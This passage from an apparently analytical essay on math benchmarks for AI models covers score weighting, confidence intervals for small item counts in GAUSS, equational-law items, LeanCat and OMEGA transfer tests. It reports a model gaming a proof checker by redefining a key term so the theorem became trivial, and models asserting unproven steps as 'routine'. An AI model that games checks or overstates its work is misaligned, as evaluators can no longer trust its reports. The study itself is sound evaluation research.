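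The balanced score gives each sub-skill equal influence, and the weighted score gives each item equal influence. The two scores always agree if every sub-skill has the same number of items. Otherwise they can rank two models in opposite orders, for example when a category has 40 items on sub-skill A and 10 on sub-skill B.

| Model | Sub-skill A | Sub-skill B | Weighted score | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
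| X | 36 of 40 (90%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 76% | 55% |
| Y | 28 of 40 (70%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 70% | 70% |

X leads by 6 points on the weighted score and trails by 15 on the balanced score. Both results are correct, because X is better at A, Y is better at B, and the winner depends on how much A counts. The two models tie when A has five-sevenths of the weight, or about 71%. A's weight is 80% in the weighted score, only because it has 40 of the 50 items, and 50% in the balanced score.

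The same thing happens in GPT-5-thinking's profile, where the two scores differ in six of the twelve categories. On the balanced score, the model did better in meta skills (67%) than in learning new knowledge (50%). The weighted score reverses the order, with 60% for meta skills and 67% for learning new knowledge. The learning new knowledge category has two items on reading, which the model passed, and one on self-directed learning, which it failed. The weighted score therefore gives reading twice the weight of self-directed learning, while the balanced score weights them equally.

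Zhang and colleagues use the balanced score as their main measure, so that sub-skills with many items don't dominate a category. This makes sense when the number of items reflects how easy they were to find. But balancing makes a score less precise, because it gives more influence to the sub-skills with the fewest items. In the example above, the margin of error for model X is about 9 points on the weighted score and 13 on the balanced one, because half of the balanced score comes from B, which has only ten items. A blueprint with 25 items for each sub-skill would make the two scores identical.

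### What one, two or three items can show

The forty GAUSS items are spread thinly across sub-skills. Sixteen sub-skills have one item each, seven have two, two have three, and one has four. GPT-5-thinking passed 17 of the forty items.

To estimate the uncertainty in these results, we can treat a sub-skill's items as a random sample of all the items someone could write for it. The true score is the percentage of all those possible items that the model would get right. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the observed score, calculated so that 95% of repeated samples would give a range containing the true score.

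The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of items. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this method fails on short tests. If a model gets everything right or everything wrong, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the margin of error, as though the result were certain. This would happen on 23 of GAUSS's 26 sub-skills.

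Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items for imaginary models whose true accuracy they knew. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They add that the problem remains for sub-tasks within a large benchmark, since each needs its own interval based on its own items.

The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, includes every true score that would not make the observed result too unlikely, and it does not use the bell curve. GPT-5-thinking failed the only self-directed learning item. A model with a true score of 97.5% would fail a single random item 2.5% of the time, which is the chance of error the method allows at each end, so the interval runs from 0% to 97.5%. GPT-5-thinking passed both transfer items. A model with a true score of p passes two out of two with probability p², which equals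 2.5% when p is about 16%, so the interval runs from 16% to 100%.

The exact method often gives wider intervals than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer either Edwin Wilson's approximate formula or a Bayesian interval, which here starts by assuming that every true score is equally likely. The table shows the intervals that all four methods give for GPT-5-thinking's results.

| Sub-skill | Passed | Usual method | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian |
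|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking abstractly | 1 of 3 | −20% to 87% | 1% to 91% | 6% to 79% | 7% to 81% |
| Transferring methods | 2 of 2 | 100% to 100% | 16% to 100% | 34% to 100% | 29% to 99% |
| Reading advanced materials | 2 of 2 | 100% to 100% | 16% to 100% | 34% to 100% | 29% to 99% |
| Self-directed learning | 0 of 1 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 97.5% | 0% to 79% | 1% to 84% |
| Applying strategies | 0 of 4 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 60% | 0% to 49% | 1% to 52% |

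The number of items matters more than the choice among the last three methods. Under any of them, GPT-5-thinking could be poor or excellent at transfer. The profile describes self-directed learning as a weakness, but the result is also consistent with the model succeeding on most items that test it.

The contrast between 33% for abstraction and 100% for transfer is just as weak. The model passed three of these five items. If those three passes had been distributed at random, they would have included both transfer items 30% of the time.

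The score on all forty items, 42.5%, is less uncertain, with an exact confidence interval of about 27% to 59%. GAUSS therefore supports a rough estimate of the model's overall performance much better than it supports the skill profile.

These calculations are generous to GAUSS because they treat its items as a random sample, when its designers picked hard ones. At best, the intervals describe how the model would do on other items chosen the same way. Asking the model each question many times would show how reliably it solves those items, but not how it would do on different ones.

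### How many items are enough

The usual formula is unreliable on short tests, but it is good enough for planning longer ones. To get a margin of error m, a sub-skill needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

items. We don't know p in advance, so it is safest to use 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of ten points, m is 0.1 and n comes to 96. All 26 sub-skills together would need about 2,500 items, more than sixty times as many as GAUSS has.

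A margin of ten points is still too wide to distinguish a true score of 55% from one of 70% with much confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, or about 10,000 in total. Scores near 0% or 100% need fewer items. If the true score is 90%, about 35 items give a margin of ten points. But designers who want to distinguish between strong models avoid items that nearly all those models get right.

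Comparing scores on two sub-skills takes more items than measuring either score alone. If each score has a margin of error of ten points, the difference between them has a margin of about 14, and reducing that to ten takes 192 items per sub-skill. Comparing two models on one sub-skill takes fewer items because both models answer the same ones. If the models are about equally good and disagree on 20% of the items, 77 items are enough for a margin of ten points on the difference.

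Items on the same topic provide less information than the same number of unrelated items, since a model that knows the topic tends to get all of them right. Suppose a test has 96 items, eight on each of twelve topics, and results on the same topic have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average score is then 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4 times as large as for unrelated items, so the 96 items are only as informative as 40 unrelated ones. The six GAUSS items on random curves are such a cluster. In simulations of clustered items, Bowyer and colleagues found that even a standard correction to the usual formula gave unreliable confidence intervals on short tests.

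Existing benchmarks show how hard the target is to reach. Bowyer and colleagues note that FrontierMath had around 300 problems in 23 subject categories, some with fewer than three problems. The average is about 13 per category, which gives a margin of error of about 27 points. More than 60 mathematicians worked on those problems, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. Of the 35 abilities in *Beyond Scores*, only three have at least 96 items in all three benchmarks: arithmetic operations, algebraic expressions and equations, and synthesis and evaluation. In its own checks, the paper compares scores for an ability between benchmarks only when each has more than ten items for it, and only 19 of the 35 abilities meet that lower standard.

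A test needs fewer items if each one counts toward several skills. If every item tested three of GAUSS's 26 sub-skills, about 830 items would provide 96 for each. But a wrong answer would then lower three scores at once, and the scores would be harder to tell apart. Reporting less detail also reduces the number of items needed. Scores for the twelve categories would take about 1,150 items, and scores for the three domains fewer than 300. A benchmark with forty items would do better to report one overall score with its interval, and to present the results by skill as examples of what the model got right and wrong.

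### Who sets the weights

Even with thousands of items, someone has to decide how much each skill counts toward a combined score. GAUSS gives equal weight to every sub-skill in a category, so each sub-skill's weight depends on how the category is divided. Intuition has four sub-skills, so geometric intuition makes up a quarter of the category score. If plausibility checks and numerical estimation were merged into one sub-skill, geometric intuition would make up a third, although nothing about geometry or the model would have changed.

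GAUSS doesn't combine its categories into an overall score, but a reader might. GPT-5-thinking's average is 42.5% if items count equally, 39% if sub-skills do, and 35% if categories do. When categories count equally, the only modelling item, about the sex ratio of lampreys, makes up a twelfth of the total, eight times as much as each of the four items on applying strategies.

With equal weights, a point on one skill also counts as much as a point on another, which makes sense only if the items are comparably hard. An easier integral might have raised GPT-5-thinking's computational fluency score from 0% to 100%, and its average too, with no change in its ability to calculate.

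No set of weights suits every purpose. A journal editor who wants help checking submissions cares most about evaluating arguments, while a mathematician exploring a new theory might care more about abstraction and learning from papers. Publishing the results for each sub-skill, with the number of items, lets both apply their own weights and work out which weights would change the ranking, as with the 71% in the example of models X and Y. If one model is at least as good as another on every sub-skill, no weights can rank it lower.

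If designers are free to choose the weights, a company could also pick the ones that favour its own model after seeing the results. It could do the same by changing the number of items per skill, which sets the weights in a plain accuracy score. This matters when a developer pays for the test. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath questions, as Besiroglu and colleagues disclose, and FrontierMath is used to rank OpenAI's models against those of its competitors. If designers publish the blueprint and the weights before testing any model, outsiders can check that nobody changed them afterwards.

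## Testing reasoning about abstract structures

Reasoning about an abstract structure means working out what follows from a list of axioms without using anything else about the objects. The conclusion then holds for every system that satisfies the axioms. Suppose an operation * has two identity elements, e and f, so that combining either of them with any x, in either order, gives x. Then e*f equals f because e is an identity, and it equals e because f is an identity, so e and f are the same element. This argument applies to the addition of numbers, the composition of rotations and every other operation with an identity element.

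One system is enough to show that a statement does not follow from the axioms. *Rózsa* (2026) explains that, for equations, each axiom must hold for every choice of elements in that system, while the statement has to fail for only one choice. A good test of abstraction needs items that ask for derivations and items that ask for counterexamples, because a model that can manipulate equations may still be poor at inventing a counterexample.

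Zhang and colleagues define the GAUSS sub-skill of thinking abstractly as reasoning about general structures, such as groups, graphs or vector spaces, "rather than specific instances". GAUSS tests this with three items. Two concern an arbitrary operation on a set and the third concerns the real line, so none covers graphs or vector spaces. GPT-5-thinking passed one of the three.

### A law between constant and commutative

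An operation is constant if all its products are equal, meaning x*y = z*w for all elements x, y, z and w. It is commutative if x*y = y*x for all x and y. Every constant operation is commutative, but addition is commutative without being constant. In one GAUSS item, the model must find a single equation that every constant operation satisfies and that implies commutativity, but that is not equivalent to either property. The equation can't mention fixed elements such as zero.

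One answer is (x*x)*y = y*x. To prove that it implies commutativity, we substitute into it repeatedly:

1. Replacing y with x gives (x*x)*x = x*x. Replacing y with x*x gives (x*x)*(x*x) = (x*x)*x. Together these show that (x*x)*(x*x) = x*x. If we call any element of the form x*x a square, then every square s satisfies s*s = s.
2. Replacing x with a square s gives (s*s)*y = y*s. Since s*s = s, this means s*y = y*s, so squares commute with everything.
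3. Let s = x*x and t = y*y. By the law, s*t = (x*x)*t = t*x = (y*y)*x = x*y. In the same way, t*s = y*x. Since s and t commute, x*y = y*x.

Constant operations satisfy the law because both sides are products. The minimum of two numbers isn't a constant operation, but it also satisfies the law, since both sides equal the smaller of x and y. Addition is commutative but violates the law, because (x+x)+y differs from y+x unless x is zero.

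GPT-5-thinking proposed x*(y*z) = (z*x)*x instead. It correctly noted that every constant operation satisfies this equation and that taking the maximum of two numbers, which is commutative, does not. For the main step, proving that the equation implies commutativity, it wrote only that "a short equational chase" would work.

No such derivation exists. A counterexample has four elements, 0, a, b and c, with a*b = c and every other product equal to 0. In x*(y*z), the second factor is 0 or c, so the result is 0. In (z*x)*x, the first factor is 0 or c, so the result is also 0. The equation therefore always holds, but a*b is c and b*a is 0. The grader called the model's argument "complete nonsense" and gave it no credit.

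The reference solution also contains a small mistake, the claim that every commutative operation with x*x different from x for some x violates the law (x*x)*y = y*x. A constant operation on two elements is a counterexample. The law is still a correct answer, since addition violates it.

### A doubtful pass

The item that GPT-5-thinking passed asks for a proof that an operation is subtraction in an abelian group (a group whose operation is commutative) exactly when

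x*(y*(z*(x*y))) = z

for all x, y and z. One direction is school algebra, since x − (y − (z − (x − y))) simplifies to z. In the other direction, the solver has only the equation and must construct zero, negatives and addition from it, then prove that they obey the group axioms.

GPT-5-thinking correctly defined 0 as x*x and x + y as x*(0*y). But in its proof that x + y = y + x, it wrote a chain of equations that ended with x + y = y, which is false in any group with more than one element. It then described the remaining details as routine. It also left out most of the proof that addition is associative, describing it as "just symbolic manipulation".

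The missing proof of commutativity is short once we know that x*x = 0 for every x and that z*0 = z. Setting y = x in the equation gives x*(x*z) = z, so multiplying twice on the left by the same element changes nothing. Multiplying both sides of the original equation on the left by x and then by y gives z*(x*y) = y*(x*z). With x = 0, this becomes z*(0*y) = y*(0*z), which is z + y = y + z.

The rubric's only point is for a correct proof, and the grader awarded it. Zhang and colleagues wrote "Same as GPT" in place of a reference solution, so the grader had no independent proof to compare with the model's. A stricter grader would have given the model zero out of three for abstraction.

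### Is a question about the real line abstract?

The remaining item asks whether countably many disjoint closed intervals can cover a nonempty open interval. The literal answer is yes, because the closed interval from 0 to 1 covers the open interval from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues meant to ask whether the closed intervals can fill the open interval exactly, and they cannot. GPT-5-thinking answered both versions, but its proof of the second was wrong. It picked two of the closed intervals and assumed that no others in the collection lay between them, although others could.

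For a correct proof, we stretch the open interval to the whole real line and look at the set of all endpoints. This set is countable, and it is closed because its complement is a union of open intervals. Every endpoint has other endpoints arbitrarily close to it. For instance, the points just to the right of a right endpoint belong to other intervals, whose left endpoints are even closer to it. But a nonempty closed set with this property is always uncountable, which is a contradiction.

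The item would fit better under constructing proofs, because it is about a specific instance, which the definition of the sub-skill excludes. The last step is a case of a general theorem about complete metric spaces, which are sets with a notion of distance and no missing limits, so the item does have an abstract solution. But a solver can carry out the whole argument on the real line without mentioning metric spaces.

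The problem has an abstract side that the item doesn't test. For the rational numbers, the answer changes to yes, because there are countably many of them and each is a closed interval of length zero. Any valid proof must therefore use a property that the real numbers have and the rationals lack. GPT-5-thinking's argument used only the order of the points, so it would also "prove", falsely, that the answer is no for the rationals. Asking which property of the real line makes the answer no would test abstraction more directly.

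### Answers that were already public

All three items had public answers or well-known sources before GAUSS appeared in September 2025. Zhang and colleagues took the interval problem and its solution from a 2010 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao. For the law between constant and commutative, they cite MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians. The Equational Theories Project, which Tao later started, dates the MathOverflow question to 16 July 2023. Tao repeated the answer on social media two days after that. The project's blueprint, *Equational theories* (2024), gives a full proof as a numbered theorem.

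Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) note in *The Equational Theories Project* that the equation for subtraction comes from an old result by the logician Alfred Tarski. Project members discussed it in October 2024 (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024).

The pass may reflect a remembered solution, as with the olympiad problem in the creativity category. A lack of solutions to remember can't explain the two failures, since complete solutions to both problems had been online for years.

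### Tests built from equational laws

The Equational Theories Project could supply millions of items like these. Its participants took the 4,694 equations that involve a single operation, used at most four times. By April 2025 they had determined, for all 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different equations, whether the first implies the second. They recorded the results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

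If one equation implies another, a finite chain of substitutions proves it, but no general procedure can decide every case. Even short equations can have consequences that are hard to prove. The equation x = (y*x)*((x*z)*z) implies that all elements are equal, but all known proofs of this were found with the help of a computer.

Most pairs would make poor test items, though. About 63% of the implications are false, so a model could score about 63% on a random sample by always answering "false". About 86% of the true implications are uninteresting, because the first equation forces the set to have at most one element and so implies every other equation. Bolan and colleagues found 1,496 such equations, which a solver can often recognise at a glance because a variable stands alone on one side and doesn't appear on the other. They regard building a well-calibrated benchmark as an open problem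 and say they lacked the expertise to do it.

In March 2026, Tao and the mathematician Damek Davis used these results for a competition, which Tao announced in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026). Contestants wrote a "cheat sheet" of at most 10 kilobytes to help cheap models decide whether one equation implies another. The practice set had 1,000 randomly selected problems, which Tao called rather easy, and 200 that are hard to solve with the obvious strategies. Without help, the cheap models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A good prompt raised this to 55–60%. Tao noted that frontier models could solve many of the problems with some effort.

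His example asks whether x*(y*z) = (z*w)*w implies x*(y*x) = (x*y)*z. It does not. One counterexample has six elements, 0, p, q, r, s and t, with p*q = s, s*r = t and every other product equal to 0. Both sides of the first equation are then always 0, but the second equation fails when x = p, y = q and z = r, because its left side is 0 and its right side is t. Finding such a counterexample takes some invention, but a model can answer "false" without finding one.

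In *Less Is More*, the contestant Cázares (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 400 hard problems without a cheat sheet. The model got 59.75% right, but it was biased towards answering "true", judging 82.6% of the true implications correctly and only 38.0% of the false ones. Cázares also describes a rival entry that contained no algebra, only instructions to count variables, measure how deeply the brackets were nested and apply a fixed decision rule. It scored 80% on one set of hard problems and 59% on another, so a high score on the first set is weak evidence of abstract reasoning.

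In the second stage of the competition, a correct label alone earns nothing. According to *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (2026), an entry must back each "true" with a Lean proof and each "false" with an operation that satisfies the first equation and violates the second. But contestants may use any search program to find the proof or counterexample, so the score measures the whole system. To measure the language model's contribution, a tester would have to run the same system without it.

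Automated theorem provers, which long predate language models, are already good at this kind of search. In a reply to Tao's 2023 post, a mathematician pointed out that these programs can determine which implications hold once somebody has proposed the equations. In the GAUSS item, the solver has to propose an equation, which is a different skill. For short equations, the solver can now look up the answer in the project's results. New items could use equations with five operations, of which there are 57,882.

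### LeanCat and category theory

*LeanCat* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests abstraction in a much larger theory, category theory. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for composing arrows. Sets and functions form one category, and groups and the maps that preserve their structure form another. A theorem about all categories applies to both. LeanCat contains 100 theorems, grouped into eight clusters, for models to prove in Lean.

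| Cluster | Problems | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Basic properties | 18 | Kinds of arrows and special objects |
| Adjunctions | 11 | Closely matched pairs of functors (maps between categories) |
| Reflective and coreflective subcategories | 4 | Parts of a category that best approximate the objects outside them |
| Concrete categories | 8 | Categories whose objects are sets with extra structure |
| Limits and colimits | 32 | General ways to combine objects, such as products |
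| Cocompletions | 5 | Enlarging a category by adding colimits |
| Abelian categories | 12 | Categories that behave like the category of abelian groups |
| Monads | 10 | Algebraic structure described by a functor |

Three specialists chose the problems, mostly from standard textbooks. Language models drafted many of the formal statements, and the specialists kept the correct ones. Lean experts wrote the missing statements at a three-day workshop, and two more reviewers checked everything. Each item is one theorem with no hints or intermediate steps. Lean must accept the proof without placeholders or added axioms, so a proof with a gap can't pass as it could in the subtraction item.

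Xu and colleagues gave general-purpose models the formal statement of each problem and four independent attempts to prove it. They also built LeanBridge, a program that lets a model search Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, and revise its proof after reading Lean's error messages. LeanBridge allows up to four rounds and also gives the model a description of the problem in ordinary language. The table shows how many problems some of the models solved.

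| Model | Method | Easy (of 20) | Medium (of 40) | High (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 attempts | 11 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | LeanBridge | 14 | 7 | 0 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 attempts | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | LeanBridge | 13 | 10 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 attempts | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | LeanBridge | 12 | 7 | 1 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 32 attempts | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

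These models date from 2025 and the strongest models are now several versions ahead, so the scores are most useful as a baseline. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved nothing above the easy level, even though it was trained specifically to write formal proofs. Xu and colleagues suggest that such provers have adapted too closely to olympiad and undergraduate problems. They present LeanCat as a companion to FATE, a series of formal benchmarks in abstract algebra.

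Xu and colleagues call the collapse in performance from easy to hard problems an "abstraction gap", but part of it comes from how they labelled the problems. Each difficulty rating averaged two scores out of 10, one from two mathematicians and one based on how the five general-purpose models did on the problem with LeanBridge. A problem that all five models solved got 0 on the second score, so its rating could not exceed 5. Ratings up to 5.54 counted as easy, so the problem was labelled easy whatever the mathematicians thought. The same models were therefore bound to do worse on the hard problems.

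The low overall scores don't depend on these labels, but they don't show that abstraction is the obstacle. Testing that would require comparing them with scores on Lean problems that are about specific objects but otherwise equally hard, and LeanCat doesn't include this comparison.

### Abstraction, library knowledge and notation

A model can fail a LeanCat problem even if it can reason about the abstract structure. For example, it may not know which definitions and theorems Mathlib contains, or it may have the right idea but write invalid Lean.

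The clearest evidence about library knowledge comes from an experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which Gemini 3 Pro solved 20 problems with LeanBridge and 12 when the search function was turned off. Missing library knowledge therefore explains some of the failures, although a theorem found by searching may also supply a missing mathematical idea. Even without search, the model solved more problems than the 8 it solved in four independent attempts. This may be because it could read Lean's error messages or because it had a description in ordinary language, which the independent attempts didn't include.

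Notation also affects performance, at least for some models. With LeanBridge, GPT-5.2 solved 24 problems when it received both the ordinary description and the formal statement, but only 14 when it had to write the formal statement itself from the description. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 11 either way.

Xu and colleagues also read through failed attempts at the medium and hard problems and found five common kinds:

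- A "math failure" is a wrong strategy that no correction to the Lean code could save.
- A "Lean grammar failure" is code that Lean can't process, even if the idea behind it is sound.
- A "hallucination failure" uses theorems that don't exist in the library.
- A "lazy failure" skips a definition or intermediate result that the model needed to develop.
- A "hack failure" changes the meaning of the problem so that the proof becomes trivial.

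The first kind of failure suggests weak mathematical reasoning, the second trouble with notation, and the third mainly gaps in library knowledge. A lazy failure could have more than one cause. Xu and colleagues give examples of the kinds but no counts, so the share of failures due to each cause is unknown. They report that pure syntax errors were much less common than errors of meaning or strategy. Hack failures are also a problem for scoring. In one case, the model redefined a key term so that the theorem became a tautology, and Lean accepted the result.

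Benchmark designers could separate the causes of failure by setting the same theorem in three forms. In the first, the model writes an ordinary proof for an expert to grade. In the second, it writes a Lean proof with the relevant library theorems listed, and in the third, it writes a Lean proof without the list. A model that fails only the third form probably does not know the library well enough. A model that passes only the first has trouble with Lean, and one that fails the first has trouble with the mathematics.

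A concrete version of each problem would help to show whether a model fails because it is weak at abstraction or because the problem is hard in general. For the law (x*x)*y = y*x, the concrete task could be to check whether the minimum of two numbers satisfies it, and the abstract task could be to prove that every operation satisfying it is commutative. The two tasks should be about equally hard for people, so the concrete one would probably need a more complicated operation than the minimum.

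Equational laws suit this kind of test because the axiom fits on one line and the proof needs no library. For example, GPT-5-thinking failed to find a law between the constant and commutative laws, and that failure was unrelated to Lean or Mathlib.

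## Testing the transfer of methods between areas of mathematics

Transfer means using a method from one area of mathematics on a problem in another. (Whether training in mathematics helps with other subjects is a different question.) The solver has to notice that a method from elsewhere might apply, translate the problem into the language of that method, and carry the method out while checking that its hypotheses, the conditions under which it works, still hold. A solver can fail at any of these steps.

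The first step in the coin-toss construction of the set A is to notice that a question about lengths can be restated as one about probability. The second is to treat binary digits as coin tosses and the length of a set as the probability that a random number falls in it.

The third step relies on a theorem about random sums. If the tosses are independent and the nth toss moves the total up or down by aₙ, the total converges with probability one when a₁² + a₂² + … is finite. For moves of 1/n, the squares add up to π²/6, so the theorem applies. For moves of 1/√n, the squares add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. With probability one, the total then fails to converge, so A has length zero. The translation works equally well for both versions, so the only way to distinguish them is to check whether the sum of squares is finite.

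### The two GAUSS items

GPT-5-thinking's score of 100% for transfer is based on two items. The item about the set A includes a hint to use probability, which removes the first step by naming the area the method should come from.

The model failed at the later steps too, although the grader gave it full marks. It placed small, non-overlapping intervals around each fraction between 0 and 1. On each interval it put a continuous bump, positive on the left half and negative on the right, and chose at random whether to turn the bump upside down. It added the bumps to get a continuous function and took A to be the set of points where this function is positive. But a continuous function that is positive at a point is also positive on an interval around it, so A contains whole intervals, which the problem forbids. The non-overlapping intervals can't exist either, since any interval around one fraction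 contains infinitely many others.

The model also wrote that its argument works for every choice of signs, so the argument did not depend on randomness. Even a correct version would not have been the probabilistic construction the item required. The grader approved a construction "using random power series", but the answer contains no power series.

A blog post, *Probabilistic Proofs of Analytic Facts* (2006), gives the problem and the start of GAUSS's reference solution almost word for word, and credits the construction to the mathematician Bálint Virág. The date on the post may be wrong, but the shared wording suggests both texts have a common source. A model that had memorised the solution could have passed without transferring a method from one area to another.

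The second item is a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street. Someone picks a red point and a blue point at random in a square, and the solver must find the probability that some point on the side nearest the blue point is equally far from both. Jane Street's *Beside The Point* (2024) solves it by drawing two circles through the blue point, centred on the two ends of that side. An equally distant point exists only when the red point lies inside exactly one of the circles, so the probability is an area averaged over all positions of the blue point. It equals (1 + 2π − ln 4)/12, or about 0.4914.

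GPT-5-thinking derived this answer correctly, while o4-mini-high failed. The printed response first describes a numerical estimate and then restarts with "Absolutely", as though the tester had asked for an exact calculation. The rubric gives one of its three points for turning the question into geometry, which is a form of translation. But turning probabilities into areas is the standard method for random points in a square, so the problem does not seem to require the solver to bring in anything from another area of mathematics.

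If Zhang and colleagues had marked the first answer wrong, GPT-5-thinking's transfer score would have been 50%, and its score for meta skills would have fallen from 67% to 42%. The remaining pass would have been on a problem solvable by the usual methods of its own area.

### OMEGA's matched training and test sets

A larger test of transfer needs some control over which methods a model has practised. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gets this control by generating problems with computer programs. It uses 40 templates in six areas: arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry, and logic and puzzles. A template is a problem with blanks, and a program fills them in and works out the answer. Each template is meant to require one method and has a measure of complexity, such as the size of a matrix.

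Each test set comes with a matching training set. The researchers train a model on one kind of problem and then test it on problems that differ in a specific way. OMEGA has three kinds of test, adapted from Margaret Boden's work on creativity:

- Exploratory tests use harder problems of the same kind. After counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon, the model has to count those in a regular twelve-sided polygon.
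- Compositional tests combine two methods that the model has practised separately. After finding common factors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, it has to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which is x² + 1.
- Transformative tests call for a method that the model has not practised. In training, the model goes through cases to count the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. In the test, it has to count the n-letter words it can make from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. The quick way is to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter.

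The compositional example comes closest to transfer between areas. Euclid's algorithm, which finds common factors of whole numbers by repeated division, also works for polynomials, so a solver could carry it over from arithmetic to algebra. But a solver could instead factorise both polynomials and find the factor they share. Transformative tests require a change of method, but the new method usually belongs to the same area. For example, going through cases and counting everything then subtracting the exceptions are both methods from combinatorics.

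Sun and colleagues first tested four leading models of early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini) without extra training. Accuracy was close to 100% on the simplest problems and fell to almost zero on the most complex. They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Each experiment used 1,000 training problems. The table shows how training changed the model's accuracy.

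| Test | Problems like those in training | Changed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory, logic puzzles | Up 61 points, from 30% | Up 53 points |
| Exploratory, geometry | Up 31 points, from under 15% | Up 8 points |
| Compositional | Often above 69% after training | Little or no gain in most settings; up 15 points in the best |
| Transformative | Large gains, such as 56 points for matrix rank | Often still 0%; up 10 points in one setting, down 30 in another |

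Sun and colleagues read the model's solutions and found that it had made the 10-point gain on a transformative test while still using the practised method, which happened to be enough for some of the simpler problems. The final answers alone would not have shown this. The 30-point fall was on matrix rank, where the model had scored 70% before training. It evidently already had a way to solve many of those problems, and training on the familiar method made it worse at them.

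In later experiments, small models had more success combining familiar skills than finding new methods. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. After training, it succeeded on 60–70% of combinations it hadn't practised, such as a moving box with gravity, compared with almost none before. Its success rate on qualitatively new kinds of motion stayed near zero.

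*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) used OMEGA again, to test models of about 7 billion parameters. The trained models solved 56–60% of 100 compositional problems, but they had 32 tries at each, so these figures are not comparable with ordinary accuracy. Of 100 transformative problems, the base model solved 42 before the extra training, and another 34 were not solved by any version of the model.

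Many of those 34 were of a type named after Abraham de Moivre. One of OMEGA's examples is the equation x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns it into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic equation in t⁵, and the real solution is the fifth root of 8 minus the fifth root of 4. The substitution makes the solution only a few lines long, but somebody who doesn't already know it is unlikely to think of it. Whether a model solves the equation may therefore depend only on whether it has learned the substitution.

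A benchmark like OMEGA can also stop testing transfer if researchers train a model on the kinds of problem that are supposed to be new to it. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), the model OLMo3-7B solved 45.4% of a set of compositional and transformative problems within 64 tries, and 39.4% when it had learned from a less varied set of worked solutions. But its training included other problems from the same pool, so it had already practised these kinds of problem.

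### Shared approach against shared topic

In 1981, the psychologist Michelene Chi and colleagues found that experts sort physics problems by the underlying principle, such as conservation of energy, while novices sort them by visible features, such as inclined planes. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, cite this work as a reason to ask a similar question about language models. Does a model that will face probability problems learn more from other probability problems or from problems in another area that are solved by the same method?

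The main experiment used two topics, probability and combinatorics, and two approaches, invariants and double counting. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same throughout a process. Suppose a gambler with 3 coins bets one at a time on fair tosses until he has 10 or none. His expected number of coins is always 3, so he reaches 10 with probability 3/10. Invariants work in combinatorics too. If we write the numbers 1 to 10 on a board and keep replacing two of them with their difference, the sum stays odd, so the last number is odd.

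Double counting means counting the same collection in two ways. For example, adding up the handshakes each guest at a party made counts every handshake twice, so the total is even.

The two topics and two approaches combine to give four sets of 500 problems. Goudarzi and colleagues held out each set in turn as the target. They compared a model trained on the other set that used the same approach with a model trained on the other set that covered the same topic. The last column shows the average lead of same-approach training across five models.

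| Target | Same-approach training | Same-topic training | Lead of same approach (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, invariants | Combinatorics, invariants | Probability, double counting | 12.0 |
| Probability, double counting | Combinatorics, double counting | Probability, invariants | 5.6 |
| Combinatorics, invariants | Probability, invariants | Combinatorics, double counting | 19.5 |
| Combinatorics, double counting | Probability, double counting | Combinatorics, invariants | 6.2 |

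### Why the rotation matters

A single row could be misleading, because one training set might be better than another for reasons unrelated to transfer, such as clearer solutions. The rotation corrects for this because every set appears once in each of the two training columns. Suppose the set on combinatorics and invariants is so well written that it adds 8 points to a model's score on any target. This raises the lead in the first row by 8 points and lowers it in the last row by 8, so the average doesn't change.

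Goudarzi and colleagues express this as a formula. The accuracy on target τ after training on source σ is

A(σ → τ) = μ + u(σ) + v(τ) + w(σ, τ),

where μ is a constant, u is the quality of the source, v is the easiness of the target, and w is how well that source suits that target. Within a row, μ and v cancel because both models face the same target. Over the four rows, the u terms cancel as well. What remains is the average difference in w.

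The w term includes the benefit of a shared approach, but also anything else that makes a source suit a target. For example, problems with the same approach may look more alike. Goudarzi and colleagues found that, on average, problem statements were more similar when the problems shared a topic than when they shared an approach. The exception was combinatorics with invariants, the row with the largest lead, where the most similar problem from another set shared the approach slightly more often than the topic (52.8% against 47.0%). The comparison covered only the statements, but the models trained on worked solutions, which may have similar phrasing or forms of answer when they share an approach.

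### Results and limits of the experiment

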